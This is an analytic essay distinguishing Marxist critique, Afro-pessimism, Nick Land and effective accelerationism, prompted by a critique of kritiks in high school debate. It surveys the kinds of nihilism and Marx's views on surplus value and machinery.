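# Accelerationism, nihilism and radical critique: how Marxist and Afro-pessimist thought differ from Nick Land and effective accelerationism

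## The charge of "nihilist accelerationism" and what it runs together

Accelerationism is a family of views holding that people should speed up, rather than resist, processes already under way in capitalism or technology. Nihilism is the denial that anything has value, meaning or moral authority, though in political talk the word often means only a wish to destroy institutions with no plan to replace them. Critics now apply both words to students and online writers who think society is beyond reform. In July 2023 Maya Bodnick, who had competed in school debate from the age of 12, wrote in Slow Boring's *How critical theory is radicalizing high school debate* that American high school debate now gives students an incentive to advocate "nihilist accelerationism" in order to win.

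Bodnick starts with the kritik, an argument that attacks the assumptions behind the other side's case or the topic instead of the proposal. Debaters who run kritiks, in her account, condemn American institutions as rotten to the core. They conclude that reform is hopeless, so the only thing left is to burn it all down. Judges, many of them former debaters who liked such arguments, vote for kritiks. A student with national ambitions therefore has to argue this way, or at least learn to reply without disputing the radical premises. Bodnick thinks the habit continues outside debate. She writes that this type of logic leads young people to call both parties equally bad and to disengage from elections.

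Bodnick uses the phrase "nihilist accelerationism" once, near the end, and never defines it. Neither word fits her evidence very well. Staying away from elections does not accelerate anything. Of the three sample kritiks she prints, only an Afro-pessimist one mentions burning anything down. Admittedly, that one goes straight from a rotten society to the burning, and a debate camp taught it. The article also shifts from advocacy to belief, since Bodnick's argument concerns what students say to win rounds, while the subtitle describes debate as "creating a generation of nihilists".

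Readers such as the biologist Jerry Coyne took the charge in its strongest form. He wrote in *The decline and fall of high school debating in America* (2023), published on Why Evolution Is True, that many debaters "advocate a dismantling of America", whatever system they are discussing.

Both parts of the phrase had circulated among debate coaches for some years. NFHS's *Introduction to Kritiks* (2016), a set of training slides hosted by the National Federation of State High School Associations to help students beat kritiks, calls most kritiks "profoundly nihilistic" because their users insist that everyone understand something but are very unclear about what to do as a result. It describes the Marxist kritik as the view that capitalism is the root of all evil and that we should work to speed its demise. These two charges are hard to reconcile, because someone who wants to hasten the end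 of capitalism to clear the way for communism may be badly wrong but has a definite idea of what to do.

### Kritiks and the debate round

Policy debate, the oldest of the American school formats, sets two teams of two against each other over a topic that stays the same all year. The 2026–27 topic is that the federal government should establish national health insurance, according to *2026-27 CX Debate Topic*, a page from the Texas school league UIL. A.C. Snider's *A Policy Debate*, a University of Vermont guide, describes the order of speeches. The affirmative team opens with an eight-minute speech that argues there is a harm, explains why present policy will not cure it, presents a plan and explains why the plan would work. A member of the negative team then cross-examines the speaker for three minutes. The negative team has eight minutes to respond, and it can dispute the case, predict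 bad effects, offer a rival plan, object that the plan falls outside the topic, or run a kritik. Each debater gives one long speech and, later, a five-minute rebuttal. The affirmative speaks last, and a judge picks the winner. Throughout the debate, everyone pretends that the government would enact the plan, a convention that debaters call fiat.

A full kritik has four parts. Against national health insurance, a Marxist team's "link" to the other side's case might be that the plan treats care as a way to keep workers fit for their employers. The "implication" would be that such reforms prop up an economic order that makes people ill. The "alternative" would be a movement to end that order, and the "framework" would be an argument for judging the round by which team explains society better rather than which has the better bill.

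Using this form doesn't commit a debater to radical politics, let alone to burning. *Kritiking as Argumentative Praxis* (Zompetti and Lain, 2005) treats the kritik as a way of bringing unstated assumptions into the open. For example, a debater who wants more American military training for Egypt has assumed that Egypt is a legitimate nation-state, and an opponent may attack that assumption. The NFHS slides include a kritik from the writer Chengxin Pan, who argues that treating China as a threat makes it one and that we should therefore stop, which a foreign ministry could do without any change of regime.

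Opponents of the kritik have long complained that it offers no alternative. They argue that the present system has the same faults as the plan, so those faults are no reason to reject this plan in particular, and that millions will die while the judge rethinks. Zompetti and Lain reply that rethinking can be the alternative. The judge votes to begin a process of questioning, and a rule that every objection must apply to the plan alone would silence anybody who wants a radical overhaul. This seems a good enough answer to the charge of having no position. It is a weaker answer to the claim that millions will die, although the plan saves nobody either, since fiat is only the pretence that it will be enacted. A vote for rethinking is not a vote to destroy anything or speed it up.

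### Critical theory, strict and loose

Bodnick traces the whole trend to critical theory, a term with a strict sense and several loose ones. The strict sense comes from Max Horkheimer's 1937 essay *Traditional and Critical Theory* (English edition, 2002). Horkheimer directed the Institute for Social Research, a group of mostly Jewish Marxist scholars who had moved from Frankfurt to New York after the Nazis closed the institute. He describes traditional theory as explaining facts within a social order it takes as given, whereas critical theory examines the order itself. It aims to do more than remove "one or other abuse", because Horkheimer regards the abuses as necessarily connected with the way society is organized.

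That is partly the despair of reform that worries Bodnick. But Horkheimer goes on to say that the division of labour and of classes originates in human action, so people could plan it. He blames unemployment and economic crises on the way society organizes production, and he thinks technology could already support a community of free people. He wants a society that meets the needs of the whole community and aims at "the happiness of all individuals". He also writes that intellectuals who had put blind faith in the workers risked falling, after a crushing defeat, into a pessimism and nihilism "just as ungrounded as their exaggerated optimism had been".

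One could still make the coaches' complaint against Horkheimer, since he offers no blueprint and admits that nobody can yet point to examples of how people will live in the society he wants. But lacking a blueprint is a different fault from lacking an aim. The NFHS slides also misrepresent him by saying the Frankfurt scholars believed that communism would inevitably arrive and that welfare measures only delayed it by "masking" capitalism's evils. Horkheimer denies that the workers' situation guarantees them correct knowledge, and he says that striving for a society without exploitation does not yet bring it about.

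The term is now used well beyond the Frankfurt School. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* (2023) distinguishes the Frankfurt tradition from a broader family of theories that engage with the goals of social movements (such as feminist, queer, postcolonial and critical race theory), and from the "Theory" of French post-structuralists such as Michel Foucault and Jacques Derrida. In a footnote, Bodnick adopts Wikipedia's definition of critical theory as any approach that tries to reveal, critique and challenge power structures, and that traces social problems more to structures and cultural assumptions than to individuals. This definition would cover nearly all of these traditions.

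This is probably an accurate report of how debaters talk, but it cannot support her conclusion because it doesn't address what should happen once somebody has revealed the power structure. A trade union lawyer might fit this description. The meanings of related terms have shifted in much the same way. The legal scholar Bridges traces how "critical race theory" rapidly changed its meaning in online argument, and blames wider social and political processes more than the technology.

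### Six positions and five questions

Bodnick's phrase could cover at least six positions. Marxist critique holds that capitalism exploits workers and generates its own crises, and that people can replace it with something better. Afro-pessimism, whose best-known authors are Frank Wilderson and Jared Sexton, holds that modern society depends on excluding Black people from the category of the human. Landian accelerationism, named after the British philosopher Nick Land, holds that capitalism is a self-amplifying process with no purpose beyond itself, and that humans do not control it and should not try to. Left accelerationists follow Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, who proposed in 2013 to take over the technology built under capitalism and develop it beyond capitalism. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement to develop technology, above all AI, as fast as possible through markets.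 The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts that a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos launched it in May 2022. Militant accelerationism is the far-right doctrine that violence should hasten social collapse.

Even the four positions that share the name "accelerationism" have different aims. Benjamin Noys, the critic who coined the term in its present sense, suggests in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025) defining it as a movement to embrace technology and abstract thinking so as to "punch through to a postcapitalist future". That definition fits Srnicek and Williams but leaves out e/acc, whose members are happy with markets, and far-right accelerationists, who want collapse. In *The No-Human Future*, Vincent Lê, posting as vincentl3, describes one group of accelerationists who dream of burning down the world and building a white ethnostate from the ashes, and another who expect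 technology to lift humanity close to paradise.

Bodnick's phrase fits Land better than any other writer. Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) describes commerce and industry as exciting each other in a runaway loop, and calls the loop "inherently nihilistic" because it appeals to nothing beyond itself. Yet Land also writes, "The process is not to be critiqued." Land therefore rejects critique (*Kritik* in German), the activity Bodnick used the phrase to describe.

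Five questions separate the six positions better than the labels do.

1. **What is wrong with the present order?** People who agree that it is rotten may have in mind private ownership, racial exclusion, democracy, or too much regulation.
2. **Can reform mend it?** Reform here means change through the order's own laws, elections and courts.
3. **Who or what brings change?** It could be a class or a movement, a few armed men, engineers with investors behind them, or a process that nobody steers.
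4. **Should anyone speed up the process already under way?** Believing that a system is doomed does not settle this, since one might prefer to slow it, leave it or replace it.
5. **Is human welfare the measure of the result?** And if so, the welfare of which humans?

Someone who says "the system cannot be fixed" has answered no to the question about reform, but may mean either that piecemeal repairs fail, as Horkheimer does, or that nothing would ever work. The speaker has not yet taken a definite position on the other four questions.

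The sentence implies that something is broken but doesn't specify what, so a Marxist student and a white supremacist could both accept it while agreeing on almost nothing else. Horkheimer could say it of an economy that produces for private gain while others go without. White supremacists say it too. The militant accelerationism that Vox (2019) describes rests on the idea that Western governments are irreparably corrupt, and its followers dismiss voting as pointless.

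The speaker also has not said who will bring about the change. Horkheimer relies on a conscious struggle in which theorists work with an oppressed class. The militants rely on chaos they can create themselves. In Land's view, capital revolutionizes itself more thoroughly than any outside revolution could, which leaves people very little to do.

The militants want to hasten a collapse, and Land wants to go further into the market. Horkheimer wants people to bring a blind process under deliberate control, which is nearly the opposite of letting it run. They differ just as much on whose welfare matters. Horkheimer counts everyone's happiness, an ethnostate by design counts only some people's, and Land describes mankind as the "temporary host" of a process whose only purpose is itself.

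Bodnick's inference from "reform is hopeless" to "burn it all down" therefore needs two premises she does not supply: that destruction is the only alternative to reform, and that someone ought to pursue it. Making the conclusion accelerationist requires the further claim that a collapse is already under way and people should speed it up, while making it nihilist requires the claim that nothing of value need come afterwards. Some students may well believe all of this, but a student can think reform hopeless and stay at home on election day without believing any of it.

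## Nihilism, pessimism and the belief that reform is impossible

A student who thinks reform is hopeless may still be a nihilist for some other reason, depending on what the critic means by nihilism. In the encyclopedia entry *Nihilism*, the philosopher Richard Joyce (2013) warns that the word "is not a well-defined term" and separates moral, existential and political nihilism. Friedrich Nietzsche used it in yet another sense.

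### Kinds of nihilism

Moral nihilism, in its most exact sense, is what philosophers call error theory. On this view, moral judgements are claims of fact, but none are true because the facts they require do not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* compares the error theorist, who takes "stealing is wrong" to be a real but untrue assertion, with an atheist, who thinks the same of "God loves you".

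Joyce points out that moral error theory does not commit anyone to behaving badly. People who fear that we would all run wild assume that morality alone keeps people kind. The theory also does not imply that everything is permitted, because without moral facts nothing is morally permissible either. An error theorist need not want to overthrow a government, but she cannot call one unjust and mean it literally. A debater who sincerely calls American institutions rotten to the core is therefore far from being a moral nihilist.

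Existential nihilism is the view that life has no meaning or purpose. Alan Pratt, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nihilism*, thinks this is what most people now mean by the word. The view has no obvious bearing on politics. Joyce notes that someone can deny that life has a purpose and still believe in good and evil, and that Albert Camus, who accepted that the universe is purposeless, spent most of his energy on how to live well in it.

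The political nihilism of 1860s Russia got its name from Ivan Turgenev's novel *Fathers and Sons* (1862). In chapter X, Bazarov, a young doctor, says that he acts only on what is useful, and that he denies everything because denial is most useful at present. When someone objects that people must also build, he replies that building is not his business: "First must the site be cleared." But his grievances include officials who take bribes, a lack of roads and the absence of a single honest judge, which any reformer might have complained of. His disciple Arkady is more alarming. He says, "We demolish because we are a force," and adds that a force need account to no one.

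Reference works disagree about whether political nihilism includes any hope of improvement. Donald Crosby, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nihilism* (1998), defines it as a call for the complete destruction of political institutions with "no positive message" about what should replace them. Pratt defines it as the belief that such destruction must come before any improvement. Pratt's definition fits the Russian nihilists better. According to Joyce, they meant to overthrow the existing order by violence, but they also hoped for a new moral order with freedom as its supreme value. He suggests associating the word with "annihilation" rather than "nothing". Crosby's definition is closer to the word's modern use as an insult, which was already developing in Russia. By the late 1870s, Pratt writes, the word covered anyone with ties to a clandestine group that advocated terrorism.

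Nietzsche used "nihilism" for something that happens to a whole culture. His notes on *Nihilism*, mostly from 1887, define it as the condition in which "the highest values devaluate themselves" and the question "why?" finds no answer. Christian morality taught people to prize truthfulness, and when they examined that morality truthfully, they could no longer believe in it. Nietzsche considers nihilism active when it is a sign of strength, because the spirit has outgrown its old goals. At its height, active nihilism becomes a violent force of destruction. Passive nihilism, of which his example is Buddhism, is a weariness that attacks nothing and looks for whatever soothes or numbs. Nietzsche never published these notes as a book. His sister and Peter Gast assembled *The Will to Power* (1901) from his notebooks after his mental collapse, so the arrangement may not reflect what he intended.

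By Nietzsche's standard, even a person with fervent values can be a nihilist of sorts. He counted socialism among the "incomplete" nihilisms (New Statesman, 2007). In one of his notes, he describes it as an attempt to keep the old faith in the triumph of truth, love and justice while moving it to this world. In the same note, he mocks the liberal John Stuart Mill for still believing in good and evil. A critic who called radicals nihilists in this sense would have to say the same of most of their moderate opponents.

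### Pessimism, cynicism and wanting an order to end

Pessimism is the expectation that things will not improve. Cynicism is the belief that people who claim to serve others are really serving themselves. Revolutionary negation is the political demand that the existing social order end. None of these is the belief that nothing has value. Pessimism even seems to require values, because someone who expects things to get worse must have some idea of what would be better.

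Nolen Gertz, in *What Nihilism Is Not*, calls pessimism close to the opposite of nihilism. In his example, a pessimist at the bottom of a well asks the rescuers why they bother when we are all going to die anyway. A nihilist, in his account, hides from despair, often cheerfully. A cynic feels disdain more than despair and can enjoy life, especially when laughing at politicians who call themselves selfless. Gertz also distinguishes apathy from nihilism, because a person who cares about nothing need not think that nobody else should care. His definition of nihilism as evasion is unusual and would include many contented people, but one can accept the distinctions without it.

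These attitudes often occur together. A debater may expect nothing from the next election, think both candidates are frauds and want prisons abolished, and a listener who dislikes all of this may well hear it as nihilism. Most people accused of nihilism have not claimed the word, though a few writers accept it, including Calvin Warren, who defends a "Black nihilism". Land applies the word to capitalism.

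### From "cannot be reformed" to "nihilist"

Critics seldom spell out how they get from a radical's despair of reform to nihilism. American Compass' *Recommended Reading*, a commentary on a wave of protests, quotes Daniel Mahoney calling them a nihilistic "assault on the nation's cultural and political patrimony" and adds that other thoughtful people use the same word. The argument behind such remarks is presumably something like this:

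1. Radicals hold that the present order cannot be reformed.
2. Whoever holds this has no positive values.
3. Therefore radicals are nihilists.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but premise 2 is false. William Lloyd Garrison, the American abolitionist who edited *The Liberator*, thought that slavery could not be improved and that the country had to end it at once. He came to believe that slavery had corrupted the Constitution. He refused to vote, and on 4 July 1854 he burned a copy of the Constitution before a crowd in Massachusetts. His views and actions, including the burning, match most of what worries Bodnick. Yet Garrison condemned slavery because he believed that every person had an equal right to liberty, and he was clear about what he wanted in its place.

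Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, shared those values, but he broke with Garrison in 1851 after deciding that abolitionists could use the Constitution against slavery. They disagreed about what American law could do. Each man could later claim to have been partly right, since the Thirteenth Amendment ended slavery through the Constitution's own procedure, but only after a civil war. Whether an order can be reformed is largely a question about means, so people who want the same thing can answer it differently.

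The Russian nihilists rejected state, church and family together, yet freedom was their highest value. Their example answers a defender of the inference who might object that abolitionists opposed one monstrous institution, whereas today's radicals condemn everything. Nietzsche thought the pathological thing about nihilism was "the tremendous generalization", the leap from the failure of one set of values to the conclusion that there is no meaning at all. The critic makes a similar leap and attributes it to the radical.

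### A better version of the charge

The critic could make a much stronger argument about conduct instead of values. Someone who rejects every available means of improving things, and describes no alternative, may behave as a nihilist would, whatever they privately value.

In *German Nihilism* (1999), a lecture he gave in New York in 1941, the political philosopher Leo Strauss describes young Germans of the years after the First World War, some of them in his view very intelligent and very decent. They hated the future that communists promised, a peaceful world in which everyone had small pleasures and nobody had to make a real sacrifice. They accepted the communists' prediction that the only alternative to the revolution was the ruin of civilisation, and they chose ruin. Strauss insists that their motive was moral. They could not say what they wanted instead ("Their Yes was inarticulate"),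 but their rejection was enough to lead to destruction. When they looked for teachers who could explain what they wanted, they found writers who, knowingly or not, prepared the way for Hitler.

That last step is probably the best reason to take the charge seriously, because people who know only what they are against may be easy to recruit. Fukuyama (2025), in *A Chilling Prediction by Leo Strauss*, also brings the charge against America's "post-liberal" right, which in his view hates liberalism without a coherent idea of what should replace it. But the thinkers he cites do have aims, however unattractive. He reports that Patrick Deneen and Adrian Vermeule seem to hope for a society with a shared religious morality, and that Curtis Yarvin wants hierarchy and strong government. The post-liberals do not agree with one another, and a movement can be incoherent even when each of its members knows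 what he wants.

Strauss first defines nihilism, tentatively, as a desire to destroy the present world without a clear conception of what should replace it. He then redefines it as the rejection of the principles of civilisation as such, by which he means science and morals, because he does not want to call even the most radical critic of modern civilisation a nihilist for that reason alone. He also objects to Hermann Rauschning's portrayal of the Nazis as revolutionaries without aims, which he thinks confuses an aim with a programme. Strauss writes that the gangster John Dillinger "probably had no program, but he doubtless had an aim", and argues that if lacking a programme were enough, every opportunist would be a nihilist. He also distinguishes intention from effect, allowing that a communist revolution might have nihilistic consequences without communism being a nihilist movement.

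Two Russian revolutionary programmes of the 1860s suggest that the lack of a blueprint for a future society is a poor test of nihilism. Bakunin's *Revolutionary Catechism* (1866) sets out libertarian principles and a federal direction, but leaves future generations to build a full anarchist society. Nechayev's *The Revolutionary Catechism* (1869) also leaves the future to those who will live in it, and most socialists could endorse its stated aim, the complete liberation and happiness of the masses. But Nechayev's method is to increase the people's miseries until they revolt. He calls the task "terrible, total, universal, and merciless destruction", and he considers anything that helps the revolution triumph to be moral.

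Nechayev's concern for the happiness of the masses would have been worth very little to a peasant whose life he had deliberately made worse. The charge about conduct is fair in his case because nothing he claims to value limits what he is prepared to do, even though he strongly favours one means and so does not reject them all. Bakunin's programme is just as vague about the finished society, but it contains principles to which a follower could hold him. It therefore seems more useful to ask what a radical would refuse to do than to ask for a plan of the future society.

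Garrison passes by either standard, and he still had other means, since he gave up voting but went on publishing and lecturing for decades. The same may be true of a student who boycotts elections and organises a rent strike. A student who rejects every means and does nothing comes closer to Nietzsche's passive nihilist, but the harm is mostly a lost vote.

### Three hard cases

A religious believer who expects the world to end soon may think the present order is beyond reform, reject every human means of saving it and look forward to its destruction. She is still neither a moral nor an existential nihilist, because she believes in good and evil and in a purpose for everything. She is a political nihilist only if she tries to bring the end about. The charge about conduct does not apply to her either, because it depends on having no alternative and she can describe one. Gertz might disagree,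 as he regards answering this world's faults with an ideal other world as nihilistic. Nietzsche, by contrast, calls Christian morality "the great antidote" to nihilism in his notes, for as long as people believe it. But if she were in charge of a sea wall and let it crumble, her neighbours would still drown, which suggests that judging people by whether they have an alternative can excuse conduct that does real harm.

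Suppose a student posts ironic "nothing matters" memes and votes in every election. Read literally, the memes express existential nihilism, but the student could mean them and vote without contradiction. Tartaglia (2025), in *Neutral Nihilism*, argues that nihilism only describes human life as having no cosmic goal, which is neither good news nor bad. A person can accept that and still care who runs the schools. The memes could also be more troubling. Pratt reports Karen Carr's worry that "cheerful nihilism", an easy-going acceptance of meaninglessness, leaves people with little resistance when somebody imposes ideas by force, and Gertz thinks pursuing irony can be a way to detach oneself from life. Voting is some evidence against both concerns, although people also vote out of habit. The student may therefore be an existential nihilist, but shows no sign of moral or political nihilism.

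A voter who backs a candidate only to cause disruption is harder to clear of nihilism, even though voting is the most orthodox political method. If the voter hopes that a shock will make room for something better, the reasoning is Bazarov's, and it may be reckless without being nihilistic. If the voter simply wants the institutions to break and doesn't care what follows, Crosby's definition of political nihilism fits. In a note of June 1887, reprinted by ArtsJournal (2006), Nietzsche describes such people more harshly, as losers who "destroy in order to be destroyed" and force the mighty to become their hangmen. Strauss would still credit them with an aim, since they want at least company in defeat. Researchers have tried to measure this wish for chaos with surveys. Of the three people, this voter is the closest to a political nihilist, but could still believe that the order can be reformed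 and prefer to see it break.

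## Marxist critique of capitalism and its view of technology

Marxists can answer the charge of having no values more easily than most radicals can, because much of their criticism is what philosophers call immanent critique. It judges a society by the standards its defenders profess and by the conflicts within its practices, rather than by an outside ideal.

Marx's speech *On the Question of Free Trade*, given in Brussels on 9 January 1848, is a good example of his critique of capitalism. Britain had recently repealed the Corn Laws, its duties on imported grain, and the manufacturers who campaigned for repeal had promised workers cheap food and high wages. Marx responds by quoting David Ricardo, the economist free-traders most admired, who had written that with cheaper foreign corn "wages will fall and profits rise". He also quotes the free-trader John Bowring, who had told Parliament in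 1835 that the power-loom was driving hand-loom weavers to the edge of starvation, but still assured people that displaced workers would find other jobs. Marx adds that the same manufacturers had been fighting a bill to cut the mill day from twelve hours to ten. He asks "Whose freedom?" free trade serves, and answers that it is the freedom of capital to crush the worker.

A free-trader cannot answer this criticism by rejecting Marx's values, because Marx relies only on the free-trader's own. The method is less effective against a slaveholder who never promised anybody freedom. It also depends on accurate facts. Marx told his audience that wages tend towards a bare minimum and that this minimum keeps falling, but British real wages rose a good deal in the second half of the nineteenth century. By the time he published *Capital* in 1867, he accepted that what counts as a necessary wage varies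 with a country's history and customs. His main criticism of capitalism in that book does not depend on falling wages.

### Surplus value in an eight-hour day

The theory of surplus value tries to explain how an employer can pay the full market wage and still profit from the worker. According to Marx, the worker sells labour-power, the ability to work for a day. Its value is the labour that goes into the worker's food, clothes, housing and upbringing, but a day's work can add more value than that. *Capital Volume One* defines surplus value as the amount by which the value of the product exceeds the value of everything that went into it.

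Suppose the day is eight hours long, and in four of them a worker adds value equal to her wage. Marx calls those four hours necessary labour. The other four are surplus labour, for which she gets nothing. Marx measures exploitation by the ratio between the two:

rate of surplus value = surplus labour ÷ necessary labour = 4 ÷ 4 = 100 per cent

Marx's own example has six hours of necessary labour at the same rate, which makes a twelve-hour day. An employer can raise the rate by keeping a worker at work longer, which Marx calls absolute surplus value. The rate also rises if the necessary part of the day shrinks, which he calls relative surplus value. This would happen if new machinery spread through the trades that feed, clothe and house workers, and halved the labour needed to make what her wage buys.

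| Case | Necessary hours | Surplus hours | Rate | Goods her wage buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 4 | 100% | same |
| Day lengthened to ten hours | 4 | 6 | 150% | same |
| Machinery halves necessary labour | 2 | 6 | 300% | same |
| Same machinery, but she wins a higher wage | 3 | 5 | 167% | half as much again |

In the last case she is clearly better off than at the start, but a larger share of her day is unpaid. Rising living standards therefore do not refute the theory, though they raise the question of why she should object to the larger unpaid share.

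No employer plans the general effect. Each installs a machine because producing more cheaply than rivals brings extra profit until they catch up. The process also has a limit, which *The ‘Fragment on Machines’* (Heinrich, 2013) takes from Marx's chapter on machinery. An employer buys a machine only if it adds less to costs than it saves in wages. At the starting point in the table, an hour of labour costs the employer only half an hour's worth of value. A machine that saved an hour of labour on each coat but added forty minutes' worth of wear would save society twenty minutes of labour per coat. The employer, however, would spend forty minutes' worth of value to save thirty. On Marx's account, low wages can therefore stop employers from adopting machines that save labour.

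### Exploitation without the labour theory of value

This arithmetic assumes the labour theory of value, which says that a commodity's value is the labour time normally needed to produce it. The main objection is that prices do not follow labour time. Two bottles of wine may take the same work to make, but if one has to lie in a cellar for ten years it will sell for more, since otherwise nobody would tie up money in it. More generally, if competition evens out the rate of profit between industries, goods that need a lot of capital per worker will sell for more than in proportion to their labour time. Marx knew this, and in the third volume of *Capital* he tried to derive prices from labour values. The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk argued in 1896 that the third volume contradicted the first. Most economists and many Marxists have abandoned the theory.

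The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in *The Labour Theory of Value and the Concept of Exploitation* (1979) that the charge of exploitation does not depend on the labour theory of value. Workers make the product, while the capitalist, as an owner, makes nothing and still receives part of what it is worth. This would be just as true if fashion alone decided the product's price. Marx had come close to the same point in his notebooks of 1857–58, where he cites the radical writer Thomas Hodgskin's remark that a road-builder may share profits with the road-user but the road itself cannot. However, small children also receive things that others have made, without exploiting anyone, so Cohen also has to show that something is wrong with the capitalist's ownership.

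In *A General Theory of Exploitation and Class* (1982), the economist John Roemer defines exploitation in terms of ownership. A group is exploited if its members would be better off, and the people left behind worse off, were the group to leave the economy with an equal share, per head, of the productive property. If ten people in a hundred own all the machines, the other ninety could leave with nine-tenths of them and would no longer have to work for the ten. The ninety therefore count as exploited, and the test doesn't require measuring hours of labour. A defender of capitalism will reply that some people own more because they saved more. Some Marxists object that Roemer focuses on who owns what and pays little attention to who gives orders at work.

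### Machinery and its capitalist use

Marx's view of technology rests on a distinction between forces and relations of production. The forces are the tools, machines, materials, skills and knowledge that people use to produce things. The relations are the arrangements that determine who owns the equipment and who has to work for whom. A power loom is a force of production, while the mill owner's title to it and the weaver's need to sell him her time are relations. In a preface of 1859, Marx wrote that relations which once helped the forces to develop eventually turn into "fetters" on them, and that an era of social revolution then begins.

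The same loom could therefore run under different social relations. *The Fragment on Machines*, part of Marx's 1857–58 notebooks, compares machines to gold, which would still be useful if it were no longer money. Marx writes that a machine likewise remains useful once it "ceases to be capital". He adds that even if machinery suits capital very well, capitalism is not necessarily the best arrangement for using it.

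In the chapter on machinery in *Capital Volume One*, Marx discusses the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. Their attacks gave the government a pretext for repression. Marx says workers needed time and experience to distinguish machinery from "its employment by capital" and direct their attacks at the latter. He took their grievances seriously. The power-loom overwhelmed 800,000 weavers, many of whom starved, and Marx writes that "History discloses no tragedy more horrible".

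Marx ridicules the economist who treats anyone objecting to the capitalist use of machines as an enemy of progress. Machinery considered alone shortens the hours of labour, Marx writes, but in the service of capital it lengthens them. The economist concludes that because machinery itself is not to blame, there is no problem. Marx compares this to a speech he invents for Bill Sykes, the murderer in *Oliver Twist*. Sykes admits to the jury that a commercial traveller's throat has been cut, but he blames the knife and warns that abolishing knives would throw everyone back into barbarism. Like the economist, he treats an objection to how a tool is used as an objection to the tool itself.

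The chapter also contains evidence that makes the distinction harder to apply. Marx says one could write "quite a history" of inventions made since 1830 solely to give employers weapons against strikes, and he ranks the self-acting mule, an automatic spinning machine, first among them. James Nasmyth, inventor of the steam-hammer, told an official commission that the self-acting tools he introduced after the engineers' strikes of 1851 had allowed him to cut his workforce from 1,500 men to 750 and had greatly increased his profits. A machine designed to make skilled workers dispensable would presumably still do so in a factory the workers owned.

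The Bolsheviks tried something like this. *A Marxist heresy?*, an essay in Radical Philosophy, recounts Noys's discussion of their "communist accelerationism", which embraced Taylorism, the American system of timing workers and splitting their jobs into small fixed motions. Much of the work stayed the same under the new owner. Marxists still disagree, including in recent writing on AI, about how much of a machine they would have to redesign as well as take over.

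### The texts that accelerationists claim

*No Speed Limit*, a short book on accelerationism, opens by discussing a science fiction novel by Lee Konstantinou in which a school of Marxists reads Marx as a set of literal predictions and so tries to spread capitalist markets throughout the world. Some real writers come close to this view. Srnicek and Williams named Marx, along with Land, as the "paradigmatic accelerationist thinker", a pairing that *A Marxist heresy?* calls "terrifyingly implausible".

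Accelerationists can certainly find material in the *Communist Manifesto*, which Marx and Friedrich Engels published a few weeks after the Brussels speech. They write that the bourgeoisie, the class that owns capital, "has played a most revolutionary part". It has built greater wonders than the pyramids and it dissolves every settled way of life, so that "All that is solid melts into air." According to *A Marxist heresy?*, French philosophers of the 1970s drew on this side of Marx, whereas the newer left accelerationists prefer the 1859 preface and its argument about fetters. Marx and Engels even want workers to "increase the total of productive forces as rapidly as possible", but only after winning political power and while taking capital away from its owners. The measures that follow include a progressive income tax, free schools and an end to children's factory labour in the form it then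 took.

The Brussels speech is better evidence. Having attacked the case for free trade almost from beginning to end, Marx finishes by voting for it. Protective duties are conservative, he says, while "the free trade system hastens the social revolution", and he supports it in that sense alone. Land calls this passage Marx's own "accelerationist fragment" and takes from it the idea that destroying capitalism and intensifying it are the same thing. Marx's reasoning seems to be this:

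1. Free trade breaks up old nationalities and pushes the conflict between workers and employers to an extreme.
2. The sharper this conflict becomes, the sooner revolution will come.
3. Revolution will free the workers from exploitation.
4. So there is reason to vote for free trade, whatever it does to workers in the meantime.

This is an accelerationist argument in the ordinary sense, since it recommends speeding up a process already under way. It is also uncomfortable, because Marx has just described weavers dying of hunger and still votes for more of the same. Critics often summarise such reasoning as "the worse, the better". Land cannot borrow the argument because he has no use for premise 3, without which Marx would have no reason to vote this way. *A Marxist heresy?* argues more generally that, for Marx, capitalism's constant upheaval counts as progress only from the standpoint of a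 future without capitalism.

Marx's argument in the speech also rests on more than a wish for things to get worse. He thought protection would build up the same large-scale industry and lead back to free trade, so voting for it would not have spared the weavers for long. He expected free trade to remove the "curtains" that hid the workers' true enemy from them, so his hope concerned what workers would understand as well as what they would suffer. He also admired how English workers had used the quarrel between landlords and manufacturers. They sided with the manufacturers so that they would have only one enemy left, and the landlords took revenge by helping the workers pass the Ten Hours' Bill, which the workers had demanded for thirty years. Marx approved of the workers' strategy, saying they "have not miscalculated", which he would not have done if he had wanted their lives to get worse.

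Premise 2 has aged badly. Britain kept free trade for the rest of the century and had no revolution.

Marx's *Fragment on Machines*, part of the *Grundrisse* notebooks first published in Moscow in 1939–41, opens *#Accelerate* (2014), the anthology that Robin Mackay and Armen Avanessian edited to give accelerationism a history. Marx argues that as industry develops, wealth comes to depend less on hours of work and more on science and machinery. The worker steps aside and becomes a "watchman and regulator". Marx calls the knowledge built into production the "general intellect", an English phrase that *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* connects with British campaigns for popular education in the 1820s. Yet under capitalism labour time remains the measure of wealth and the source of profit, even as employers keep reducing the labour that each product needs. Marx therefore calls capital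 "the moving contradiction" and predicts that "production based on exchange value breaks down".

Marx writes that capital "works towards its own dissolution", but also that "the mass of workers must themselves appropriate their own surplus labour". The first claim would appeal to accelerationists, since it suggests that people who want capital gone might as well automate everything quickly and wait. But Marx argues that until workers appropriate their surplus labour, the most advanced machinery makes them work longer than they did with the crudest tools. Once they have, free time replaces labour time as the measure of wealth, and everyone can use it to develop in the arts and sciences. Land objects that left accelerationists rely on a "wholly artificial distinction" between capitalism and the acceleration of technology. Marx's comparison with gold draws much the same distinction, in the text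 that opens the accelerationists' anthology.

Heinrich thinks the prediction of a breakdown was a mistake that Marx later corrected. Marx observed that people do less direct labour and concluded that labour time no longer measures value, but this does not follow on his own mature theory. Suppose a coat once took four hours of tailoring and used up one hour's worth of machinery, and new equipment cuts the tailoring to half an hour but raises the machinery used up to an hour and a half. The coat's value falls from five hours to two, and the tailor's share of it from four-fifths to a quarter, but that value still consists entirely of labour time.

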